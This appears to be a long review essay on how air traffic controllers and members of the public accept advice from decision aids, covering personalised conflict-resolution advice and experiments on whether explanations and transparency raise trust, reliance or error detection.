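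The instructions could have widened the gap too. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Westin sees no reason for this to have biased the comparison, because it applied equally to both kinds of advice. But if a controller knows that all the advice is safe, her main reason to refuse it is that she prefers another solution. In a real control room she would also have to consider whether the computer was wrong, and her preferences might matter less.

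The manual session always came before the advised one, so controllers had more practice by the time they received advice. The extra practice could have changed how much advice they accepted overall, or which solutions they preferred. It is less likely to explain why they treated the two kinds of advice differently, because both kinds appeared in the same later sessions.

The recorded solutions may not have reflected settled habits, either. Many of the controllers had little experience, and all were using a new display. Several said the display made speed changes practical, though en-route controllers seldom use them. The controllers also could not change altitude, because all the traffic stayed at one level. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, some studies found that controllers resolve conflicts by changing altitude more often than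 heading. Controllers with that preference would not have seen their first choice even in an exact replay of their own solution.

The "computer" in the experiment offered only solutions that humans had produced, so the results do not directly show how controllers would react to the mathematically optimal solutions that had prompted the research. The survey describes a later study that came closer to testing this. Guleria and colleagues offered controllers solutions that matched their usual behaviour, solutions that minimised travel time, and compromises between the two. Controllers favoured the familiar solutions most and the compromises almost as much, but accepted fewer of those that only minimised travel time. A program that offered compromises might therefore save some travel time without losing much acceptance.

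### One in four of their own solutions refused

The researchers were most surprised that controllers rejected some of their own solutions. In the thesis chapter on the experiment, Westin reports 64 rejections out of 256, or 25 per cent. The project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61, or 23.8 per cent. An earlier chapter of the thesis matches the page, reporting that controllers accepted 76.2 per cent of their own solutions. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

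Controllers took 6.0 seconds on average to reject their own disguised solutions, longer than they took to accept either their own or a colleague's. They took even longer to reject a colleague's solution, although Westin had expected them to reject the less familiar advice more quickly.

CORA's designers had tried to win controllers over by offering solutions that most of them would recognise. The replays were much closer to what each controller had done, yet controllers still rejected a quarter of them. The researchers suspected that controllers were inconsistent, or disliked advice from any source, and designed follow-up studies to find out.

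## Why controllers refused their own solutions, and a later test with machine learning

Controllers in the replay experiment refused about a quarter of their own solutions when they thought a computer had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). The controllers may have been biased against automation, the display may have shown too little for them to understand the advice, or they may not have solved the same conflict the same way each time.

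In the first week, five experienced controllers and nine trainees from Swedish control centres each resolved the same disguised conflict four times without advice. One aircraft was flying west and another north, both at 260 knots, on course to collide in the middle of the sector. The researchers then worked out each person's usual solution. In the third week, the participants met the conflict again, with advice that followed either their own usual solution or a contrasting one from another participant.

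In the first experiment, the geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions, so the colleagues' solutions may have been worse. The new conflict reduced this problem because the two aircraft were interchangeable, although passing behind was still shorter than passing in front. But the advice matched each participant less exactly than before, because it summarised her four attempts instead of replaying one.

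### The same advice from a colleague or a computer

The five experienced controllers worked one session with advice they believed came from another controller and one with advice they believed came from automation. A label in the advice window named the source. If controllers had refused their own solutions because they disliked automation, they should have accepted the same solutions more readily when they believed a colleague had suggested them.

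The five controllers each received four advisories, one for each combination of source and solution, and accepted 19 of the 20. The only one refused was a controller's own solution with the automation label, which fits a bias against automation, but one refusal proves very little. Westin lost part of the simulation data for one controller, so the agreement ratings and response times come from the other four. These four agreed slightly less with their own solutions than with other people's, and responded to their own slightly faster. Westin ran no significance tests because he had so few results.

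In a questionnaire comparing the two sources afterwards, the controllers on average rated the colleague's advice as safer and more efficient, and the automation's as riskier and harder to work with, even though both had offered the same solutions. They favoured the human most, by 19 per cent, when asked which source solved conflicts more as they would have. However, two of the five controllers marked every comparison as neutral, and the group reported high trust in both sources on a separate questionnaire.

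Westin compares this with an experiment by Wærn and Ramberg, in which people received help with pattern-recognition problems. Participants said afterwards that they trusted a human adviser more than a computer, but their trust ratings for individual problems did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment also had a flaw, because the human gave advice by telephone and the computer on a screen.

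The Swedish controllers' behaviour is poor evidence that the source makes no difference. When people accept 95 per cent of all advice, neither source can be accepted much more often than the other. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The timing of the advice may also have encouraged the controllers to accept it. When they worked alone, none acted on the conflict in the first 30 seconds, and they took 53 seconds on average. The advice arrived after 20 seconds, because Westin wanted them to judge it before they had settled on their own solution.

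### A display that showed more of the traffic

Westin, Borst and Hilburn varied both the display and the match between solutions in their experiment with the nine trainees (*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, 2016).

The plainer display was the ring from the first experiment, which marked unsafe headings only for the aircraft's current speed. The richer display marked them for every speed the aircraft could fly, which turned the coloured segments into parts of triangles. A wide triangle meant the other aircraft was close, and the triangle opened toward it. A trainee could also see at once whether changing speed would avoid the conflict. On the plainer display, she had to scroll through the speeds 10 knots at a time and remember how the ring changed.

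Neither display showed why the computer recommended a particular heading or speed over the other safe ones. The experiment therefore tested whether a better view of the traffic makes trainees more likely to accept advice, and could not show whether knowing the computer's reasons would do the same.

Westin expected the trainees to accept more advice on the richer display. He also expected a matching solution to help only on the plainer display, because a trainee who understood an unfamiliar solution would have less need for a familiar one. The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that followed their own solutions (78 per cent) and 12 of the 18 that followed someone else's (67 per cent). They accepted 13 of 18 on each display. Acceptance did not differ significantly across the four combinations of display and solution (p = .90), and there was no sign that the effect of a match depended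 on the display.

These results do not rule out a real effect. Each trainee received only one advisory per combination, so the 11-percentage-point gap between their own solutions and other people's came from a difference of two acceptances. A study this small could not reliably detect the 18-point gap found in the first experiment.

In the questionnaires, the trainees said the richer display gave them a better overview of the available solutions and helped them understand why the system had suggested one. They also found it more cluttered. They may not have understood the advice as well as they felt they did, because the display showed only that a solution would work. A trainee who can see that a right turn is safe may think she knows why the computer chose it, even if a left turn would have been equally safe.

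The richer display may also have changed which solutions trainees preferred. The researchers had recorded everyone's solutions on the plainer display, which made speed changes hard to judge. Trainees tended to change speed more often on the richer one, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .072) and came mainly from three people. Suppose a trainee turned the westbound aircraft every time in the first week. In the third week, she sees from the triangle that slowing it down would also work, and prefers that. If the computer recommends her old turn and she refuses it, the researchers would record that she had refused her own solution, even though she no longer preferred it.

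This could have hidden a real benefit of matching. It might also explain why trainees using the richer display agreed slightly more with other people's solutions than with their own, although that difference was not significant either. Westin concludes that a change to the display could make a personalised system out of date.

### How consistent controllers were

To test the last explanation, Westin analysed the solutions that people had produced without advice. He used the 56 solutions from the Swedish participants and 255 from the first experiment, in which 16 controllers had each resolved four different conflicts four times. The first experiment had produced 256 solutions, but one file was corrupted.

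People can be consistent in one respect and not in another, so he classified every solution in three ways:

- how many aircraft the person moved, followed by which ones, whether she changed heading or speed, in which direction and by how much
- whether the aircraft she moved first passed in front of the other or behind it
- which of the two aircraft ended up ahead.

Turning aircraft A behind aircraft B and turning B in front of A are different solutions under the first two classifications. Under the last they are the same, because B ends up ahead either way. Westin counted people as consistent if they did the same thing in at least three of their four attempts. The table shows how many met this standard for the broadest choice in each classification:

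| | Number of aircraft moved | In front or behind | Which aircraft ended up ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, conflict 1** | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| **First experiment, conflict 2** | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| **First experiment, conflict 3** | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| **First experiment, conflict 4** | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| **Swedish trainees** | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
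| **Swedish experienced controllers** | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Controllers were mostly inconsistent in the details of their solutions. In conflict 2, only one of the 16 controllers usually moved the same aircraft in the same way and direction. Only one of the 14 Swedish participants did so. The 16 controllers produced 32 different solutions to conflict 2, even when Westin ignored the exact size of each turn or speed change.

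Westin concludes that controllers were consistent in their broad choices but disagreed with one another. The evidence for consistency is weaker than it looks. Eleven of the 14 Swedish participants counted as consistent because they made the same choice at least three times out of four. If they had tossed a coin to decide between passing in front and passing behind, about nine would have counted as consistent, since 10 of the 16 possible sequences (62.5 per cent) contain the same choice at least three times.

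The figures for which aircraft ended up ahead are much higher in conflicts 1 and 4. But all the consistent controllers put the same aircraft ahead in those conflicts, as Westin had expected from the geometry. A program could learn that preference without studying anyone individually. Personalised advice is worthwhile only if a controller repeats her choice and her colleagues choose differently. The experienced Swedish controllers came closest to this pattern. Four of the five usually made the first aircraft they moved pass behind the other, and the fifth usually made it pass in front.

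Inconsistency could still account for many of the refusals. A controller who usually turns aircraft A, but sometimes slows down aircraft B, may receive her usual solution when she wants the other one. Westin and colleagues thought this variation could have caused the refusals in the first experiment. They also said they might have matched the wrong feature. If a controller cares mainly about which aircraft goes first, any solution that keeps that order might suit her, whichever aircraft it turns. A more direct test of inconsistency would check whether the least consistent controllers also refused their own solutions most often.

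Asking controllers what they prefer may not help much. When the Swedish participants described how they would solve the repeated conflict, four of the 14 said they would turn the westbound aircraft behind the northbound one, and nobody proposed the reverse. Yet in the simulation, their most common single-aircraft solution had been to turn the northbound aircraft behind the westbound one.

### Advice learned from controllers

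A program could instead learn a controller's preferences from her past solutions. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt by Van Rooijen and colleagues, who trained a separate neural network for each of 12 novices. Each network learned to predict what its novice would do from images of the ring display. These networks predicted better than networks trained on the whole group's solutions, and they worked best for the most consistent novices.

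The 2022 paper reports a larger experiment with working controllers, part of a European project called MAHALO. Thirty-four controllers took part, but the researchers excluded two because of errors in their data. Of the remaining 32, the 18 in Italy had an average of 21 years' experience and the 14 in Sweden had 16.5. The controllers first resolved six conflicts six times each, without advice. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised them on two of the same conflicts, one with aircraft converging at 68 degrees and the other at 134.

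The advice came from three sources:

- **Personal advice** followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had planned to train a network for each controller, but they had too little data for the networks to learn reliably. They therefore looked for patterns in each person's solutions and constructed her model by hand.
- **Group advice** came from a trained network, which took an image of the conflict and predicted which aircraft controllers would turn and by how much, in steps of about five degrees. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions, and the Swedish version from 1,296 solutions from both countries.
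- **Optimised advice** ignored what controllers had done. It used an existing method that treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other aircraft repel the one being steered and its destination attracts it. A learning program adjusted how far apart this method kept aircraft and how early it acted, to avoid conflicts with as little detour as possible.

The experiment could therefore test whether controllers liked personal advice, but not whether they would like personal advice that a machine had learned.

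The researchers also varied how much the screen explained. At the lowest level, a line showed the recommended heading. The middle level added a ring display with the conflict zones, and the highest added a text explanation that included how close the aircraft would get to each other. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation in both conflicts.

Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish version also let them reject the advice and move the other aircraft. An Italian controller who thought the computer had picked the wrong aircraft could not refuse the advice, so the two countries' acceptance results are not directly comparable.

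### No consistent winner

The best-liked advice differed between countries and between conflicts:

| | Agreement ratings | What controllers usually did |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy, 68 degrees** | Optimised advice scored higher than personal or group advice | Accepted optimised advice unchanged and adjusted the rest slightly |
| **Italy, 134 degrees** | No overall difference | No significant difference |
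| **Sweden, 68 degrees** | Personal and optimised advice scored higher than group advice | Accepted personal advice unchanged and often altered the rest |
| **Sweden, 134 degrees** | Personal and group advice scored higher than optimised advice | Accepted personal and group advice unchanged and often altered optimised advice |

In the three cases where agreement varied significantly with the advice, two other measures did too. One was how similar controllers thought the advice was to their own solution, which followed much the same pattern as agreement. The other was how much they changed the planned distance between the aircraft. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed it by an average of 0.54 miles with optimised advice and 1.62 miles with personal advice.

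Response time, workload and understanding showed fewer effects. Controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in the Swedish 68-degree conflict, but the type of advice did not significantly affect their speed in the other three cases. Reported workload differed only in the Italian 134-degree conflict, where it rose as the advice became less personal, but no two types of advice differed significantly. In Sweden, controllers' understanding of the advice varied significantly across the nine combinations, but follow-up tests did not show which ones differed. In Italy, it did not vary significantly. The researchers did not measure trust.

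Explanations had no significant overall effect either, and controllers tended to respond less favourably when they saw more explanation. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, controllers agreed more with group advice when explanations were fuller, but less with personal and optimised advice.

The Italian 68-degree conflict produced the most awkward result for the personal models. With the least explanation, controllers rated optimised advice as significantly more like their own solution than advice based on their own habits. The researchers had built each personal model by hand from only six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way, and how much space they left. The models had evidently missed something these controllers cared about.

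Westin and colleagues think the distance between the aircraft explains why the results differed between Italy and Sweden. In Italy, the optimised program targeted a separation of roughly 7 miles and gave its advice early. In Sweden, where the researchers gave it different options, it targeted about 10.5 miles and gave its advice later than most of the personal models did. Because the optimised advice was quite different in the two countries, the results do not show that Italian and Swedish controllers have different preferences.

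The researchers split the controllers in each country into two groups by how close their usual distance was to the optimised program's. The closer group generally responded better to optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the full explanation, half of the closer group left the planned distance unchanged, while the median change in the other group was 2.57 miles.

The researchers chose this split only after seeing the data, and there were nine people per group in Italy and seven per group in Sweden. If they compared the groups on all seven measures in every condition, they ran 84 tests, and chance alone would make about four of them significant. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer group. The pattern is fairly consistent, but it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

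It would also explain why fuller explanations sometimes did harm. The text showed how far apart the aircraft would pass, so a controller who likes to leave 7 miles could see at once that a plan for 10.5 was not what she wanted. If she had seen only a line on the screen, she might have accepted the plan.

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. But controllers agreed significantly more with personal than with optimised advice in only one of the four cases, and significantly more with optimised advice in another. The results better support a narrower claim, that controllers prefer advice that leaves about as much space as they would, whichever program produces it.

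### Arguments for and against personalised advice

The best argument for personalising advice is that familiar advice could get a doubtful controller to start using a new system. Otherwise, she may never use it enough to learn to trust it. Westin and colleagues suggest that designers first match the advice closely to the controller's own solutions, then loosen the match as she gains trust, so that the system can gradually introduce better solutions than hers. They also argue that where there is no agreed best solution, the controller can be the best judge.

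A close match can also lead controllers to trust a system more than they should. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. A controller who sees a program repeat her solutions for a month learns that it can imitate her, but much less about whether it can find good solutions she would not have considered. If the designers then loosen the match, she may trust kinds of advice she has never checked. Westin and colleagues proposed the gradual approach as a hypothesis and did not test it in their experiments.

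Kirwan and Flynn's warning that programs which imitate controllers will copy their mistakes also applies to personal models. These models depend on repetition, so they learn a bad habit more easily than an occasional lapse. A controller who regularly leaves too little space between aircraft would receive advice to do the same. A model trained on a whole group might dilute her bad habit with her colleagues' better ones, but it would also dilute her good habits.

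Personalised advice could also cause difficulties for colleagues. A controller taking over from another has to understand what her predecessor was doing and why, which is easier if they solve conflicts in similar ways. Westin thinks some workplaces, such as the flight deck, may be better off encouraging uniform methods. Personalising advice has little benefit where operators already agree or everyone can tell which solution is best.

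As a compromise, Westin and colleagues suggest a system that looks for the best solution but lets controllers adjust some of its settings, starting with the distance between aircraft. One controller might choose 7 miles and another 10, and the system would find the shortest detour that kept the chosen distance. The system would not need a large record of anyone's past solutions, and its designers could block settings below the legal minimum. Controllers who had chosen the distance themselves would also have less reason to take a familiar-looking solution as proof that the system was competent.

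## Experiments in which explanations raised, lowered or did not change trust

Explanations made little difference overall to the Italian and Swedish controllers. Other researchers have tested explanations on students, people guessing apartment prices and potential users of a skin cancer app, often in much larger experiments. Their results conflict, partly because they gave people very different kinds of explanation and because some measured trust while others measured what people did.

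### A small average effect

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this correlation moderate, but explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared).

The correlation also varied a lot around that average. Atf and Lewis calculated the average twice, first assuming that every study measured the same underlying correlation and then allowing the correlation to differ between studies. The margin of error more than doubled in the second calculation, which happens when studies disagree by more than chance would explain. Based on that increase, the true correlation in most studies probably lies between 0 and 0.4.

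Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 search results and kept only studies that reported statistics such as sample sizes and correlations. This could have inflated the average correlation, since researchers who find no relationship may not report one. Two-thirds of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the average is weak evidence about reliance. A correlation also can't establish whether explanations led to trust, because people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously. The review mainly covers older kinds of AI rather than the language models that now write their own explanations.

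Experiments that give explanations to only some people can test whether the explanations change trust. They can also show when an explanation helps.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer.

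The students initially assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who had this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this trust was unwarranted.

Suppose an aid detects soldiers by looking for human shapes and sometimes mistakes a tree's shadow for a soldier. A student who sees it report a soldier on an empty hillside may conclude that it is broken, unless she knows that shadows cause such errors, in which case the mistake looks like a limited weakness in a program that otherwise works.

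But to calibrate her trust, the student would also need to know how often the aid is wrong, which the explanation leaves out. The same explanation about shadows could accompany an aid that is wrong on 5 per cent of slides or one that is wrong on 40 per cent. It would reduce disuse of the good aid and encourage misuse of the bad one. She could make better use of the explanation by checking for shadows whenever the aid reports a soldier, but a general rise in trust does not show that anyone did this.

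### When a grade is lower than expected

People may also want an explanation when a system's output disappoints them, even if the output is correct. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) tested this with students on an online course who graded one another's essays.

The idea came from an incident in a university class. Some teaching assistants had graded homework more harshly than others, and the students with harsh graders were upset. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which calmed them. Then the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades, and the students were upset again.

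In the experiment, students graded their own essays as well as their classmates'. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades and adjusted them for each grader's bias and accuracy. Kizilcec randomly assigned students to see one of three messages with their final grade:

- The shortest gave the grade and said that it came from their peers.
- The middle one explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for easy or harsh graders and for how accurately each of them graded.
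- The longest added the individual grades from classmates and showed how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students counted as disappointed if they had given themselves over two points more than they received. The analysis covered 103 students:

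| Message | Mean trust, grade lower than expected | Mean trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Grade only (39 students)** | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| **Grade and procedure (34 students)** | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| **Grade, procedure and individual grades (30 students)** | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the system significantly less than the others when they saw only the grade. This difference disappeared when the procedure was explained, but returned when students were shown the individual grades. Across all students, the choice of message had no significant effect on trust (p = .42), so a researcher who had not asked what grade they expected could have concluded that explanations made no difference.

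Kizilcec suggests that disappointed students looked harder for a reason and were willing to accept a bad grade from a fair procedure. The individual grades may then have confused them or drawn their attention back to the result. Confusion has some support, since students who saw the longest message rated their understanding lower than those who saw the middle one.

The explanation may have reassured disappointed students less than the closing of the trust gap between them and satisfied students suggests. Disappointed students' average trust was 0.70 points higher with the middle message than with the shortest, but satisfied students' was 0.48 points lower, which accounts for about two-fifths of the change in the gap. Kizilcec reports that satisfied students' attitudes did not vary with the message, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference.

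The shortest message also gave students the wrong idea about their grades, because it did not mention that an algorithm had adjusted them. Students who read the middle message learned both that the algorithm existed and that its purpose was to make grading fairer. Kizilcec acknowledges that people may need to hear that a procedure is fair before an explanation of it reassures them. An accurate description of an unfair procedure could well lower trust.

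It is also unclear whether the students should have trusted their grades. They could not reject the grades, and Kizilcec did not check whether the disappointed students had received the grades they deserved. The middle message might have equally reassured a student whose essay the algorithm had graded inaccurately.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, also found that the effect of transparency depends on what users already believe. Transparency helped people who had no idea how a system worked, but people who already had a theory could lose confidence because they fixated on the system's flaws.

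This makes Kizilcec's result slightly surprising. Most of the online students assumed that their grade was a simple average of their classmates' grades, so the middle message contradicted their assumption. Yet the disappointed students trusted the system more after reading it. They may have preferred the real method to the one they had imagined. If so, an unfamiliar method need not reduce trust when users can see its advantages.

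### A formula that anyone could read

Students who saw the middle message still could not have worked out their own grades. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a model that users could understand completely. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, they asked participants to estimate the selling prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. The simplest version used only two features:

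price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, this formula gives $840,000. Another version of the model used the same two features and six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The researchers showed some participants the formula and others only its prediction. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded predictions, with one exception. Any difference in behaviour therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

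In the first two experiments, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs.

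Participants would have made better estimates, on average, if they had copied the model. Showing them the formula did not reduce their reluctance to do so. At least in this task, hidden workings do not explain why people departed from good advice.

In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, although they followed the model no more closely. Confidence did not differ significantly in the second experiment.

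### Why people missed the large errors

The researchers also tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. They invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-feature formula values at about $1.5 million. The second and third bathrooms add $700,000 of that, because the formula values every bathroom equally, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

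Anyone who could read the formula had the information needed to spot this problem. Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The results of all four experiments were:

| Experiment | What was different | Ordinary apartments | Apartment with three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (1,250 people)** | New York prices | No significant difference in following the model | People shown the formula corrected the error less |
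| **2 (750 people)** | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | No significant difference | People shown the formula corrected the error less |
| **3 (1,000 people)** | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| **4 (800 people)** | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | Not a main question | People shown the formula corrected the error less, but only without the warning |

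Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, people studied each apartment before they saw the formula, which may be why it did no harm. The warning in the fourth experiment told people that the combination was unusual.

Information overload is a plausible explanation, but the warning does not prove it, because a message telling people to take the strange layout into account should help them whatever their reason for not doing so. For example, they might have noticed the extra bathrooms but accepted the price because the formula appeared to justify it. With the warning, people who saw the formula also corrected the error slightly less for an even stranger apartment (350 square feet with three bathrooms), although the difference was not significant (p = .10).

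A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people also learned the model's strategy. They estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. People who could see the two-feature formula began to give first estimates closer to the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the values for bathrooms and floor area from earlier examples.

Transparency may reduce a strategy mismatch by teaching users to think like the system. That should improve their estimates of ordinary apartments, where the model was better than they were. But someone who learns from the model that each bathroom is worth $350,000 will tend to repeat its mistake about an apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers changed the main experiment to avoid this kind of learning, so they did not test whether it makes people worse at catching errors.

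The third experiment also tested whether people are biased against machines, with a much larger sample than the five Swedish controllers in Westin's study. The researchers told about 200 people that the predictions came from a human expert, and a similar number that they came from a model. Both groups moved their estimates towards the predictions by about the same amount.

All the participants were members of the public doing a low-paid online task, and they could not choose whether to have the model. An estate agent might notice the bathrooms sooner. The experiments also date from a time when researchers hoped that simple formulas could often replace complicated models. Designers of large neural networks cannot show the whole calculation on a screen, so they must offer partial explanations, which could affect users differently.

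### Feeling that one understands

Opacity may also affect whether people decide to try a system. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people are reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. The researchers ran five online experiments with 2,699 people and a field study using advertisements.

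The first experiment in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) tested whether participants understood a medical process as well as they thought. They read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They then rated how well they understood the process, explained it in writing and rated their understanding again.

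After people tried to explain what a doctor does, their rating of how well they understood the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale. Their rating for the algorithm fell from 3.99 to 3.83, which was not a significant change. People had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more than their understanding of the algorithm, but they still felt they understood the doctor better.

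The researchers then tested whether an explanation would make people more willing to use the algorithm. In one experiment, a group saw a diagram of how an algorithm checks a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. In another, the diagram showed an algorithm comparing a photograph with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. Other participants saw similar diagrams about a doctor, and control groups saw no diagram.

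The explanations raised willingness to use the algorithm in both experiments. In one, average willingness rose from 4.61 to 5.31 out of 7, which brought it level with willingness to see a doctor. In the other, it rose from 4.66 to 5.49, but people still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points. Opacity therefore seems to explain some, but not always all, of the reluctance to use the algorithm.

The diagrams may also have reduced a perceived mismatch between the algorithm's strategy and a doctor's. Someone who learns that an algorithm checks a mole's border and colour, as a dermatologist does, can see that it uses a familiar method. She might be less willing to use it if she were told that it relied on patterns no doctor would recognise.

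For the field study, the researchers advertised a skin cancer app on Google. One version said that the algorithm checked how closely a mole resembled cancerous moles in shape, size and colour, while the other said only that it checked whether moles were cancerous. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked on the version with the explanation about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for the other.

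Clicks are better evidence of real interest than questionnaire answers, but these clicks only took people to the app's download page. The longer advertisement may also have attracted people because it was more specific, whether or not they felt they understood the algorithm.

None of these experiments tested whether people could tell good medical advice from bad. Participants reported how well they felt they understood the algorithm, and the first experiment had shown that such feelings can be unreliable. A diagram of the general method would be the same for an accurate app and a poor one. Greater willingness to use the app could lead people to have cancers treated earlier if it is accurate, or to put off seeing a doctor if it often misses cancers.

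### When explanations accompany bad advice

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked at reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately. In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They made an initial judgement, received advice from a machine-learning program and then gave a final answer. They did not learn how well they had done.

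Along with the program's advice, 102 of the participants saw how much features of the car had contributed to it. The other 98 saw only the advice. The program was originally right about 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

The researchers counted helpful switches, in which someone abandoned a wrong answer for the program's right one, and harmful switches, in which someone abandoned a right answer for the program's wrong one. On average, people made 0.60 helpful switches and just under one harmful switch, so the advice left them slightly worse off. After the task, they rated how transparent and competent the program was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

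People who received explanations found the program more transparent. In turn, people who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible, and both of these attitudes went with more harmful switches. When the researchers held both attitudes constant, greater perceived transparency went with fewer harmful switches. In their statistical model, the separate effects add up as follows:

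−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

The direct effect fits the idea that people who understand a program can reject its bad advice more easily. But the indirect effects through trust and responsibility outweighed it, so people who found the program more transparent made more harmful switches overall.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a program, but their figures only weakly support this. They assigned the explanations at random, and receiving one had a correlation of just 0.105 with making harmful switches and 0.097 with trusting the program. Neither correlation was statistically significant, which with 200 people would require about 0.14.

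The stronger relationships are between attitudes and behaviour, neither of which the researchers assigned. Because participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, their behaviour could also have influenced their attitudes. For example, someone who had often changed her answer to match the program's might have rated it as competent because she had followed it.

Matschak and colleagues also stress that neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted helpful switches. However, perceived transparency had almost the same overall relationship with helpful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173). People who found the program more transparent seem to have been more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong.

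Readiness to follow the program was risky here because its advice on a two-way choice was wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss. Participants who were usually right by themselves were likely to lose more correct answers than they gained by following it. If the researchers had left the program at 98 per cent accuracy, the same readiness would probably have improved most people's results.

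## Operators of uncrewed vehicles shown more of the system's reasoning

In several of the experiments with the public, people who saw more of a program's workings became no better at catching its mistakes. Researchers who work on military systems have studied the same problem with a task that has a right answer. An operator must send an uncrewed vehicle, such as a drone or a robot boat, to search an area. A computer aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A and offers another as Plan B. The aid is sometimes wrong, so the operator must decide whether to accept its advice.

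Suppose travel time counts for 80 per cent of the decision, and fuel and the risk of discovery for 10 per cent each. A ground vehicle would take 42 minutes to arrive. A drone would take 30, but a storm on its route adds 14, which makes 44, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. If the aid adds only 10 minutes for the storm, it will calculate 40 minutes for the drone and wrongly recommend it.

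The operator can work this out for herself because the map shows the storm and its effect. She has also learned the aid's method, so their answers differ only when one of them is wrong. The air traffic experiments varied the strategy and kept the computer's reasons hidden, whereas experiments with this task keep the strategy the same and vary how much of the reasoning people see.

### What each level adds to the screen

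Many designers follow a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014, called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. The model has three levels, and each one keeps everything from the level below. On the mission with the storm, they might look like this:

| Level | What the screen adds | What the operator learns |
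|---|---|---|
| **1. The plan** | The drone appears as Plan A, and travel time has the largest row in a table of priorities. | The aid prefers the drone and gives most weight to time. |
| **2. The reasons** | The table marks the drone as "better" on time, and bars show 40 minutes for the drone and 42 for the ground vehicle. | The drone won because the aid calculated a shorter journey. |
| **3. The projected outcome and its uncertainty** | A storm symbol appears above the drone's bar, with 10 minutes added to the original 30. A message might say that the storm's effect is uncertain. | The aid included the storm but added 10 minutes instead of 14. |

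An operator with the Level 2 display could still find the mistake by adding 14 to 30 and comparing the result with the bar, but at Level 3 she only has to compare two numbers.

Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in a 2016 experiment on defending a military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. People used the aid's advice more accurately when they saw more of its reasoning. They also trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Later researchers asked whether these benefits depend on how reliable the aid is.

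### Faster decisions without more trust

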